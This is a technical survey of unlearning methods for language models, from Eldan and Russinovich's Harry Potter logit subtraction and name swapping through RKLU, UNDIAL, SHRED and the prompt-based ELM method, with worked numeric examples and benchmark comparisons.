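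Eldan and Russinovich list some leaks, such as the student still naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They describe the leaks as Wikipedia-level knowledge and suspect that the forget set missed material about the merchandise and the theme park. They also found GPT-4 inaccurate as a grader. They used its grades while searching for good parameters and inspected the final model's completions by hand.

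Later measurements were less favourable. Lynch and colleagues graded the released model with a newer version of GPT-4 and got 0.09, 77 percent below the original model's score. They also argue that the score especially favours this method, because a model can score high only by writing words peculiar to the novels, which are the words the training targets. So they had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. On short answers, the released model did slightly better than the original. On questions with two options, which a model can answer without writing any words from the books, the gap between the two models shrank greatly.

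Thaker and colleagues halved the familiarity score without changing any weights, by putting a short instruction before each prompt that told the original model to answer as if it had never known the books. The instruction lowered the score less than 20 steps of fine-tuning did, and it cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 0.577 to 0.189. The familiarity score is therefore a fair measure of how readily a model talks about the novels but not of what it knows about them.

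### When extra training reorders two remembered names

The subtraction relies on further training to raise the logits of remembered tokens. Eldan and Russinovich describe a sentence where this fails. Harry leaves Dumbledore's office, eager to tell his friends about a discovery, and the text continues "On his way to find ___". The baseline might rank "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model, trained further on the books, reverses the order.

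With invented logits and $\alpha = 5$, the ReLU formula gives:

| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Change | Final logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 9.8 | −0.2 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.6 | +1.1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| the | 6 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The logit of "Hermione" rose by 1.1, so the formula subtracts 5.5 from it. The logit of "Ron" fell slightly, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. But after the softmax, most of the probability that "Hermione" loses goes to "Ron", which rises from 0.62 to 0.98. A higher $\alpha$ doesn't help, because it only lowers "Hermione" further. The forgetting target is now "Ron", so if the book also has "Ron" at this point, the student trains on the word it should forget.

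Ordinary training makes this outcome more likely than you would guess from the invented numbers. If the correct word is "Hermione", a training step pushes the logit of "Hermione" up by 0.63 units, "Ron" down by 0.62 and "the" down by 0.01. Almost all of the downward push falls on the strongest rival, which here is the other remembered name. "Ron" then looks less connected to the novels than "the" does, judging by the change in each logit.

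The effect partly cancels out over the whole forget set. "Ron" is the right answer in some passages and "Hermione" in others, so extra training tends to raise both names relative to ordinary words. The failure remains wherever the reinforced model has learned which name belongs in a particular scene, and Eldan and Russinovich trained it to learn such details.

The name swap can repair this case. If the baseline's input names Jon instead of Harry and its logit for "Ron" is 5, the reinforced model's logit of 9.8 on the original text is now 4.8 higher, and the formula subtracts 24. This suppresses both names, and an ordinary word becomes the target.

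### When the base model is already certain

Eldan and Russinovich also note that a major character's name in the prompt can make the remembered completion so probable that reinforcing the model changes almost nothing. The upward push on a correct token's logit is 0.4 when its probability is 0.6, but only 0.001 when it is 0.999. Further training therefore produces a smaller logit offset on passages the base model remembers better.

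Suppose the baseline gives "fore" a logit of 16 and "hand" a logit of 6, so "fore" has nearly all the probability, and the extra training raises the logit of "fore" by 0.1. With $\alpha = 5$, the formula subtracts 0.5, which leaves "fore" 9.5 ahead. The multiplier $\alpha$ would have to exceed 100 to put "hand" first, and a value that large would ruin the predictions wherever the extra training had moved a logit by even a fraction of a point.

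If the formula compares log-probabilities instead of raw logits, it multiplies a token's probability by $(P_{\text{base}}/P_{\text{reinf}})^{\alpha}$ when that ratio is below 1. Since $P_{\text{reinf}}$ can't exceed 1, this factor can't fall below $P_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 5$, before renormalising, a token with a baseline probability of 0.6 can lose up to 92 percent of its weight, a token at 0.9 at most 41 percent, and a token at 0.999 at most half a percent. Eldan and Russinovich used raw logits, which add the unknown constant from the previous section, so the bound is only a guide to their results.

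The same problem occurs when two names share nearly all the probability. If the model gives 0.60 to "Ron", 0.38 to "Hermione" and 0.02 to everything else, and extra training changes these to 0.605, 0.385 and 0.010, the ReLU version returns 0.60, 0.37 and 0.02, almost unchanged. Without the ReLU, the other tokens would gain probability because the extra training halved their share. That share would be multiplied by 32 before renormalising and would end at 0.41. When a prediction is this certain, the subtraction can have much effect only by raising the alternatives, which the ReLU prevents.

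### The two parts tested separately

The ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, supports these worries. Eldan and Russinovich report that with the subtraction alone, the completion score "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3" under any combination of parameters. This could mean that the score fell by at most 30 percent, to about 0.20, or that it never fell below 0.3 times its starting value, about 0.09. Thaker and colleagues' one-paragraph instruction halved the score, so the subtraction did worse than the instruction on the first reading and better on the second. On either reading, the score stayed at more than twice the 0.040 that the combined method reached in 20 steps. The subtraction alone also failed completely on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", where the baseline is nearly certain of the two names.

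Name swapping alone did much better. Eldan and Russinovich searched for the settings that kept the benchmarks highest while matching the combined method's familiarity score. They found a match, but the benchmarks suffered more:

| Benchmark | Original model | Combined method, 120 steps | Name swapping alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
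| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.619 | 0.605 | 0.589 |

The combined method lowered benchmark scores by 1.4 points on average, and name swapping alone lowered them by 3.1. WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, accounts for about two fifths of the difference, and Eldan and Russinovich give a single figure per benchmark, without repeat runs. The subtraction was not needed to reach a low familiarity score, but there is modest evidence that adding it reduced the loss in benchmark scores. A plausible reason is that the name-swapped text leaves fantasy words such as "wands" as targets, so a student trained on it needs more or harsher training to reach the same familiarity score.

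The ablation can't show that the reinforced model is responsible for the combined algorithm's results, because much of the offset can come from the name swap. Eldan and Russinovich don't report an experiment that keeps the subtraction but uses the baseline model for both the original and the name-swapped text. If that worked equally well, training the reinforced model would be unnecessary.

The novels are also a hard case for subtraction because they appear so often in the base model's training data that it already knows them well. Extra training could move the logits more on a less familiar text. Name swapping is better suited to the novels than to non-fiction, which Eldan and Russinovich warn has fewer distinctive terms, leaving less to swap.

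### Liu and colleagues' explanation

In July 2024, Liu and colleagues offered a theory of why the 2023 method works, and the subtraction has no place in it. They start from a causal picture with three variables. $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next token, and $E$ is the set of facts about the person the model should forget. The facts influence both what the text says and how it continues, so they create a link between $X$ and $Y$ beyond the one that grammar and context provide. In statistics, such a common cause is a confounder. The teacher should predict what follows from the text once that link is gone:

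$$p(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X = x, E = e)\, p(E = e)$$

The notation $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets the text to $x$, regardless of the facts that would normally produce it. The sum averages over all the facts that could be true of the person, weighted by how likely each is. A trained model has learned only the real ones. Liu and colleagues estimate the other terms by swapping names. When they change "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" to "Paul Marston was born in", the model predicts from whatever it associates with Paul Marston. Each replacement name supplies one term of the sum, and they average over 20 names. In this framework, the 2023 method is the special case with a single name.

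Liu and colleagues add two steps to the 2023 method. They explicitly prompt the model to use the replacement person's knowledge, and they move the probability of the replacement name back to the original name so that the student doesn't switch to a different person partway through a passage.

For their experiments, Liu and colleagues reimplemented the 2023 method without the reinforced model to match their own framework. They justify this by saying that Eldan and Russinovich had shown the name change to be "the major design contributing to unlearning". The familiarity scores in the ablation support that claim, but name swapping alone also did more damage to the benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues don't mention. In their test on two people at a time, the reimplementation scored 75.9 for unlearning efficacy, against 87.1 for their own version with one replacement name. Neither version used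 the subtraction, so the gap measures only the value of their two extra steps.

Leaving out the subtraction also suits their task of forgetting one person while keeping everything else on that person's Wikipedia page. Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and the student must forget this but still know that Rantzau is in Holstein. A model trained further on the page would become surer of both facts, so subtracting its increase would suppress both. Name swapping changes only the predictions that depend on the name. Their theory accounts well for name swapping, but it doesn't show that a contrast between two models is useless for removing a whole text.

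### Subtraction without name swapping

The unlearning benchmark *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made the opposite choice, keeping the reinforced model and dropping the name swapping. Its implementation trains no student and applies the subtraction whenever the model generates text. A row labelled "WHP", for *Who's Harry Potter?*, can therefore refer to a method that omits subtraction in one paper and a method that omits name swapping in another, and neither is the 2023 algorithm.

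Their formula subtracts probabilities instead of logits and has no ReLU. Taken literally, it can produce negative probabilities. For example, at $\alpha = 5$, a token whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 gets −0.5. They also trained the reinforced model for ten epochs, compared with Eldan and Russinovich's three, and at about three times the learning rate.

On the Harry Potter novels, this version stopped the model from reciting the text. Lee and colleagues measured how closely its continuations of passages matched the originals, and the score fell from 99.8 to 18.0, near the retrained model's 14.3. Its score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, far above the retrained model's 28.9. This is probably because the reinforced model trained on the novels' own sentences, so its predictions differ more from the original model's when continuing those sentences than when answering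 questions about the plot in other words. On BBC news articles, the same method lowered the question score from 63.9 to 21.2, below the retrained model's 33.1, but the score on questions about the articles it was meant to keep also fell, from 55.2 to 28.3.

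## 2024 to 2025: training on the whole subtracted distribution

Eldan and Russinovich's student learned a single token per position, and the MUSE version of their method had no student. Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, trained a student on the probability that the subtracted teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. The June 2024 preprint dealt only with personal information. In the 2025 conference version, Wang and colleagues renamed the method RKLU and added tests on the Harry Potter novels. RKL stands for reverse KL, the measure of the gap between teacher and student that worked best for them.

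### A poor teacher and a better student

The teacher uses the 2023 formula with the ReLU and leaves out the name swapping. For the tests on personal information, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat on invented biographies for five epochs to give it information to unlearn. They trained the reinforced model for ten epochs in total and set the suppression strength $\alpha$ to 8.

A model that has just memorised the biographies is nearly certain of the answers, the situation in which subtraction worked poorly in 2023. Raw logits can still change a lot when the probabilities barely change. Suppose the extra training raises an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.999. Its lead over everything else grows from 4.6 logits to 6.9. If half of that growth comes from a rise in the answer's own logit, the formula subtracts eight times 1.16, and the answer's probability drops to about 0.01.

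Wang and colleagues warn against using the teacher itself as the unlearned model. The teacher does badly on paraphrased questions, which they attribute to the reinforced model. Because the original model had already learned the forget set, the extra training mostly affects the exact wording and generalises poorly. The subtraction also harms answers on unrelated text. Like the earlier decoding methods, the teacher leaves the original weights unchanged.

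The student avoids some of these faults because it copies the teacher only on the forget set, where the subtraction works best. On other text, the reinforced model isn't involved, so stray logit changes multiplied by eight never reach the output. A paraphrased question also relies on many of the same weights as the original, so lowering the answer's probability for one should lower it for the other. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't test it.

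### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it changes when the two swap places. With $P_T$ for the teacher and $P_S$ for the student,

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_i P_T(i)\log\frac{P_T(i)}{P_S(i)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_i P_S(i)\log\frac{P_S(i)}{P_T(i)}$$

Both sums are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. Ordinary distillation uses forward KL.

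If the student gives a remembered token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the token's term in the reverse KL is $0.5 \times \log 500$, or about 3.1. Its term in the forward KL is $0.001 \times \log 0.002$, or about −0.006. Forward KL still penalizes the disagreement, because a student that gives this token too much probability must give other tokens too little. If the rest of the vocabulary counts as one token, the full sums are 0.69 for forward KL and 2.76 for reverse KL. The gradient pushes the remembered token's logit down with a strength of 0.50 under forward KL and 1.73 under reverse KL.

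The two also differ in which tokens gain. Suppose an invented biography says "Her father was a plumber", and the extra training raises the logit of "plumber" by 0.8 and that of "doctor" by 0.3, but not that of "very" (as in "a very quiet man"). With $\alpha = 8$ and made-up starting probabilities, the student's first step looks like this:

| Token | Student now | Teacher | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
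|---|---|---|---|---|
| plumber | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.40 |
| doctor | 0.08 | 0.25 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| very | 0.02 | 0.70 | +0.68 | +0.12 |

"Very" reaches 0.70 only because the subtraction lowered both professions and the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1. Forward KL trains the student to say "very", while reverse KL gives the biggest boost to "doctor", already the student's most likely alternative. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a token may have a high teacher probability because of the softmax, and that the student shouldn't learn from it. The example also shows that reverse KL doesn't always push harder on the remembered token than forward KL does.

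Both measures are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so a student that could do this would make the same predictions under either one, at least on the forget set. The choice matters because a real student stops training early and uses the same weights at every position.

### Forget quality on fictitious authors

The main test was TOFU, a benchmark for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In an early attempt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words such as "echoes" and "tides" in the titles, so the researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs beforehand. A model can learn about these authors only through fine-tuning. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data.

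Maini and colleagues measure forgetting with a truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the five $\hat a$ are wrong answers in the same form. The exponents correct for answer length. For example, one paraphrase gives an author's main genre as historical fiction, and its wrong counterpart changes this to romance. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. The ratio is low when the model has learned the answer and higher when it has not.

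Each question in the forget set yields one ratio from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest difference between the two lists in the share of questions that fall below any given ratio. The forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the two models are indistinguishable by this test, and a value below 0.05 counts as a failure. Maini and colleagues got about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ on the 10 percent task for a model that had forgotten nothing.

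The p-value also depends on the number of questions, which is 40 on the smallest task and 400 on the largest. A difference of 0.15 between the two lists gives a p-value above 0.7 with 40 questions and about 0.0002 with 400. Passing the test at the 1 percent level is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and scores fall on larger tasks partly because the test is more sensitive.

Wang and colleagues trained students on the same teacher with each kind of KL:

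| Share forgotten | Forget quality, forward KL | Forget quality, reverse KL | Probability of true answer, forward KL | Probability of true answer, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| 5% | 0.00003 | 0.79 | 0.174 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.00000001 | 0.52 | 0.257 | 0.039 |

The student trained with forward KL passes only on the smallest task. On the largest, it gives the true answers more than six times as much probability as the reverse-KL student does. The two students' generated answers overlap with the true ones almost equally, so testing only generated text would not have shown the difference. In the paper's example about an author's birthplace, the true city is still among the forward-KL student's five most likely completions.

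This comparison gives no utility scores for the forward-KL student, so the reverse-KL student may forget more only because training damaged it more. *Unilogit* (2025) offers some evidence against this explanation from a related method, which trains a model on its own predictions with the remembered token's logit lowered. At the same level of utility, models trained with reverse KL forgot significantly better than models trained with forward KL.

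RKLU also did better than the other methods that Wang and colleagues tested. TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so one very low score makes the utility low. With 10 percent forgotten and no retained text used in training, RKLU had a forget quality of 0.52 and a utility of 0.55. The gentler penalty from *Negative Preference Optimization* scored 0.10 and 0.26, and gradient ascent scored 0.0001 and 0.002. Task arithmetic, which subtracts the reinforced model's changes in weights instead of its changes in logits, scored 0.04 and 0.11. Adding ordinary training on the retained authors raised RKLU's scores to 0.65 and 0.58. RKLU did better than the other methods for any $\alpha$ from 4 to 12.

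Some of the loss on questions similar to the forget set is not visible in the utility score. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text a model reproduces in the right order. After forgetting 10 percent of the authors, RKLU scored 0.51 on questions about the authors it was supposed to keep, and 0.66 with the extra training on them. Maini and colleagues' Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 on the whole set of authors just after fine-tuning. So the student also forgets answers to similar questions that it should have kept. Performance fell much less on questions about real authors and on general benchmarks. Average accuracy on the general benchmarks fell from 58.3 to 57.3 percent with RKLU, and to 53.6 percent with gradient ascent.

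Wang and colleagues report every method at the epoch where its forget quality first peaked within ten epochs. This helps unstable methods most. In one run, gradient ascent had a forget quality of 0.03 at one epoch and $5 \times 10^{-10}$ at the next. But all these scores, including RKLU's, depend on using the retrained model to choose when to stop, and a developer who has to make a model forget real data would not have that retrained model.

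### The Harry Potter test

For the novels, Wang and colleagues took 400 blocks of 512 tokens, about 205,000 tokens, compared with the 3.1 million in the 2023 forget set. Because Llama 2 already knew the books, they trained the reinforced model for only one epoch and lowered $\alpha$ to 4. After five epochs of unlearning, they gave each model 200 tokens from the books and compared its continuation with the original. BLEU counts matching short runs of words, and higher BLEU or ROUGE-L means more copying. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model finds text more surprising, on 200 passages from Wikipedia:

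| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Perplexity | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.33 | 16.33 | 11.83 | 57.66 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 1014 | 41.57 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.37 | 4.65 | 21.51 | 56.45 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.22 | 8.54 | 12.14 | 56.13 |
| Subtracted teacher, forward KL | 0.73 | 7.87 | 12.76 | 57.11 |
| Subtracted teacher, reverse KL | 0.35 | 3.94 | 12.64 | 57.01 |

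Reverse KL left half as much overlap as forward KL, with practically the same perplexity and accuracy. The gentler penalty reached a similar overlap but nearly doubled the perplexity.

Wang and colleagues warn that these overlap scores give only a rough indication of forgetting. No version of Llama 2 was trained without Harry Potter, so nobody knows what such a model would score, and they mark no method as the best on BLEU or ROUGE-L. The lowest score is not necessarily the right one, since gradient ascent scores zero by destroying the model. MUSE's retrained model, in a different set-up, still scored 14.3. The original model here scored 16.33 before unlearning, so it already reproduced little of the books' text.

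Word overlap is also an imperfect test of knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on various forms of a TOFU forget set and 30 models without it, then checked how well common metrics separated the two groups. ROUGE scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

### Lowering only the token in the text

The reinforced model has a practical drawback that the subtraction formulas don't show. It is a copy of the model that knows the unwanted text even better, and a leak would expose exactly what the developer wanted to remove. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, avoid it by building the teacher from the original model alone. At each position, they take the original logits $z$ and lower only the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text:

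$$P_T = \text{softmax}(z - \gamma\, e_{x_t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token, $e_{x_t}$ is a vector with a one for that token and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is the subtraction strength. The student starts as a copy of the original model and trains on this distribution with cross-entropy, which is equivalent to forward KL because the teacher is fixed. Dong and colleagues call this self-distillation.

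Once $\gamma$ is large enough, raising it further barely changes the distribution. If the actual token has a probability of 0.60, a $\gamma$ of 10 reduces it to less than 0.0001, and the other tokens share the rest in their original proportions. A $\gamma$ of 30 gives almost the same distribution. On MUSE's news articles, the distance between the student and the retrained model levelled off at every setting Dong and colleagues tried, while gradient ascent and negative preference optimization collapsed with longer training.

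Their most detailed test used 200-token passages that models of the GPT-Neo family had memorised. Extraction likelihood measures how many three-word runs a model reproduces from the memorised text, and MAUVE measures how closely its ordinary writing resembles human text, with higher scores being better. For the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, the results were:

| Method | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE |
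|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Subtraction during generation, mild | 0.089 | 0.333 |
| Subtraction during generation, strong | 0.017 | 0.172 |
| Negative preference optimization, mild | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| Negative preference optimization, strong | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 30$ | 0.013 | 0.437 |

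The subtraction rows are for a method that uses a reinforced model while generating text and trains no student. It reduces memorisation as much as UNDIAL does but damages the writing more. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' view that the subtracted teacher is a poor model to use directly, but it does not show how a student trained on that teacher would have compared.

Larger models kept more of their writing quality. With 2.7 billion parameters and $\gamma = 10$, extraction likelihood fell from 0.389 to 0.089, while MAUVE fell only from 0.800 to 0.774. The memorised token was still the student's top choice at 77 percent of the positions tested, down from 97 percent. The teacher lowers the logits of all these tokens, including the many that may be easy to guess from grammar. So either the student stopped well short of its target, or the original model favoured these tokens by more than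 ten logits and they stayed on top after the subtraction.

UNDIAL lowers the actual token's logit everywhere, even for a "Harry" that the model could copy from earlier in the sentence. Eldan and Russinovich objected to the same weakness in penalties. Dong and colleagues' focused variant, which trains only on nouns and named entities, gave a better trade-off between memorisation and writing quality, but it would still lower the logit for "Harry" because that is a named entity.

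### Near-synonyms and second-best answers

Dong and colleagues describe the goal as getting a model that has memorised the text to produce its second most likely token. This works if that token is harmless. If it is another memorised name or a synonym, the teacher gives it most of the probability taken from the first token.

The example of the two best friends shows the difference. Suppose the text has "Ron" where the model gives 0.60 to "Ron" and 0.38 to "Hermione". The table below compares UNDIAL at $\gamma = 10$ with the ReLU formula at $\alpha = 8$, for two invented outcomes of the extra training. In one, the logit of "Ron" rises by 0.8 and that of "Hermione" by 0.6. In the other, only "Ron" rises:

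| Token | Original model | UNDIAL | Subtraction, both names rise | Subtraction, only "Ron" rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Hermione | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Subtraction handles synonyms and second-best answers better, but only when the extra training raises them too. If the training raises only the word in the text, the two teachers are practically identical. On a question with one fixed answer, ordinary training tends to push the strongest competing answer down, so subtraction may have no advantage there.

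The published tests point the same way but are not conclusive. TOFU's truth ratio uses a paraphrase of the correct answer, so RKLU's forget quality is evidence that its effect extends beyond the exact wording. Extraction likelihood counts only exact matches, so a student that had switched to synonyms would do well on it. Wang and colleagues didn't test UNDIAL, and Dong and colleagues didn't test a student trained on the subtracted distribution.

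*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) explicitly removes second-best answers. It also uses the original model as the teacher, but alters the teacher's predictions only at the positions where the teacher gave the actual token the lowest probabilities within the passage. These positions tend to hold names, dates and other specific facts. When the model has to forget paraphrases as well, SHRED gives zero probability to the actual token and to the most likely tokens that together make up 90 percent of the prediction. In the example above, this removes both "Ron" and "Hermione". The method needs no reinforced model, but it can't distinguish a remembered alternative from a sensible one, so it also removes ordinary words among the top candidates.

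On MUSE's questions about the Harry Potter novels, SHRED lowered the score from 0.594 to 0.237, below the retrained model's 0.289. The MUSE version of the 2023 subtraction left the score at 0.557. SHRED also lowered the score on knowledge the model should keep, from 0.669 to 0.519. Hu and colleagues describe RKLD and UNDIAL but don't include them in their experiments.

### Later benchmark results

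Independent tests of either method are scarce. Dorna and colleagues added UNDIAL, but not RKLU, to a shared code base that runs nine unlearning algorithms on several benchmarks. SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization, ranked best in their comparison of eight methods, though they note limitations in the ranking procedure. In an ablation in *Unilogit*, that paper's way of setting the lowered logit outperformed UNDIAL's when everything else was the same.

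*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used the same code base to compare six methods on TOFU, again without RKLU or UNDIAL. Negative preference optimization and two of its relatives scored between 0.919 and 0.999 for forget quality on all three task sizes. Wang and colleagues had measured negative preference optimization at 0.10 on the largest task, against 0.52 for RKLU. Gradient ascent had already made a similar jump on the smallest task, from at most 0.01 in Maini and colleagues' tests with Llama-2-7B to 0.40 in Wang and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ, so these figures don't show that RKLU has fallen behind, but they do show how much a baseline's score depends on who tunes it and when they stop.

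*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the forget quality of the same TOFU models changed significantly when paraphrases replaced the original answers as references.

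## October 2024: expert and novice prompts in place of a second model

RKLU needs a copy of the model trained further on the unwanted text. UNDIAL needs no copy, but it can lower the probability of only the word that the text contains. In October 2024, Gandikota and colleagues proposed getting the contrast from prompts. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), has one model continue the same passage twice, once prompted as an expert in the unwanted subject and once as a novice. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely under the expert prompt and raises the probability of those that are more likely under the novice prompt.

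Using prompts avoids training a reinforced model, and it leaves no copy that knows the material better than the original. It also suits requests to remove knowledge of a whole subject, such as biological weapons. A publisher can hand over the novels it wants a model to forget, but nobody has a complete list of the pages a model learned from about biological weapons. ELM still trains on sample texts about the subject, but the prompts define what the model should forget.

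### Bayes' rule with two prompts

The derivation treats the language model as a classifier. Suppose a passage follows the sentence "The following text reflects no knowledge of bioweapons". A model that has learned how such sentences relate to what comes after them can, in principle, estimate how well the passage fits the description. Write $c_+$ for the novice prompt, $c_-$ for the expert prompt and $x$ for the text that follows. The target starts from the model's ordinary probability for $x$ and multiplies it by how much better $x$ fits the novice than the expert:

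$$\hat P(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(c_+ \mid x)}{P(c_- \mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The exponent $\eta$ is the suppression strength. A language model predicts forwards, so it can't directly supply $P(c \mid x)$, the probability of a prompt given the text after it. Bayes' rule turns the question around:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

In the ratio of the two prompts, $P(x)$ cancels. The factor $P(c_+)/P(c_-)$ remains, but it is the same for every possible continuation, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The target becomes

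$$\hat P(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid c_+)}{P(x \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Like the earlier methods, this formula multiplies a base probability by a ratio, but one model now supplies all three terms. Because the formula has no ReLU, any constant added to a set of logits cancels, which avoids the zero-point problem of the 2023 formula.

The choice of novice prompt determines what counts as expertise. Gandikota and colleagues suggest either "novice in bioweapons" or "expert in biology". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "genome" has a probability of 0.30 when the prompt describes an expert in bioweapons, 0.10 when it describes a novice, and 0.35 when it describes an expert in biology. Dividing the novice probability by the bioweapons expert's gives 0.33, so the target suppresses "genome". Dividing the biologist's probability by the bioweapons expert's gives 1.17, so the target slightly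 favours it. A novice prompt may therefore suppress ordinary biology vocabulary, while a biologist prompt should limit suppression to words that distinguish weapons work from the rest of the field.

The idea came from image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, and guidance steers each step toward or away from a prompt. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Bau and two colleagues used negative guidance as the teacher, fine-tuning a student to imitate the original model as it steered away from a concept. They had to supply only the concept's name. To erase objects such as churches and parachutes, they used a guidance strength of 1.

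The image method didn't completely remove the concepts it targeted. The blog post *Erasing Undesired Concepts from Diffusion Models* argues that the method only reduces a concept's probability by a power factor. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports that a probe which changes the noise during generation could still recover images of churches from models trained to forget churches.

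### What an exponent of 500 does

A vocabulary of three tokens shows how the strength works. Suppose the model is continuing a passage from a laboratory paper, and the next token is a technical term, a general phrase or a filler word. The probabilities are invented:

| Token | Base | Expert | Novice | Novice ÷ expert | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 | Target, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
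| Technical term | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00000002 |
| General phrase | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| Filler | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.9997 |

At η = 1, the products are 0.34, 0.48 and 0.40, and dividing by their sum gives the target. The general phrase gets the highest probability, which seems a reasonable guess at what someone without the knowledge would write. The filler becomes more likely than the general phrase once η passes 1.2, and at η = 10 it has nearly all the probability.

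The filler gets the highest probability in the target even though it ranks last under the novice prompt. The ratio compares a token's probability under the two prompts, and it is highest for the filler. Raising η therefore moves the target toward the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely that token is under either prompt, rather than toward the novice's own prediction.

Gandikota and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on η = 500. At that strength, a token whose ratio is 1 percent higher than another's gains a 145-fold advantage, and a 5 percent higher ratio gives an advantage of about 39 billion-fold. Base probabilities hardly matter unless the tokens' ratios are almost identical. A token with a base probability of one in a trillion ends up more likely than one at 0.9 if its ratio is 6 percent higher.

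This weakens the protection that the base probability gives against absurd tokens such as "NetMessage". If the example also included a nonsense token with a probability of one in a billion under the base and expert predictions and five in a billion under the novice prompt, its ratio would be 5, slightly above the filler's. It would overtake the filler when η reached about 83, and at 500 it would be about $10^{40}$ times as probable. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of rare tokens with noisy ratios, so one of them could easily get the highest probability.

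So at η = 500, the formula's target is effectively a single token at each position, as in the 2023 method. But because the formula has no ReLU, it can promote any token.

A strength above 1 is useful because the two prompts sit at the start of the text, and their influence probably fades as the passage goes on. After several sentences of a virology paper, the model will continue in technical language whether its role is expert or novice. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.94 in the base prediction, 0.95 for the expert and 0.93 for the novice. At η = 1, its target probability is 0.92, so the student would learn almost nothing. At η = 10, it is 0.30. The 2023 subtraction had the same difficulty with near-certain predictions.

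This argument supports an η of 10 more readily than 500. The higher value is based on the hyperparameter sweep, where lower values weakened the erasure but also did less harm to general benchmark scores. The arithmetic above follows the published equations, which include no cap on the ratio and no minimum base probability. An implementation with either limit would have a much milder target.

### Three losses and a small adapter

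The student starts as a copy of the original model and trains on a weighted sum of three losses.

The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the student's predictions on forget-set text and the target above. As with UNDIAL, this amounts to forward KL. In the toy example at η = 1, training first pushes the logits by −0.32 for the technical term, +0.09 for the general phrase and +0.23 for the filler. At η = 10 the pushes are −0.60, −0.30 and +0.90, so the general phrase's logit is pushed down along with the technical term's.

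The retain loss compares the student with the original model on text unrelated to the erased subject. The target is the original model's prediction, so there is nothing to correct until the erase loss pushes the student away from the original on this text. The retained text can be as broad as Wikipedia or as close to the subject as general biology papers. The forget set had 5,000 texts of up to 700 characters each for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity.

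The fluency loss teaches the student what to write when someone asks about the erased subject. It works in two stages:

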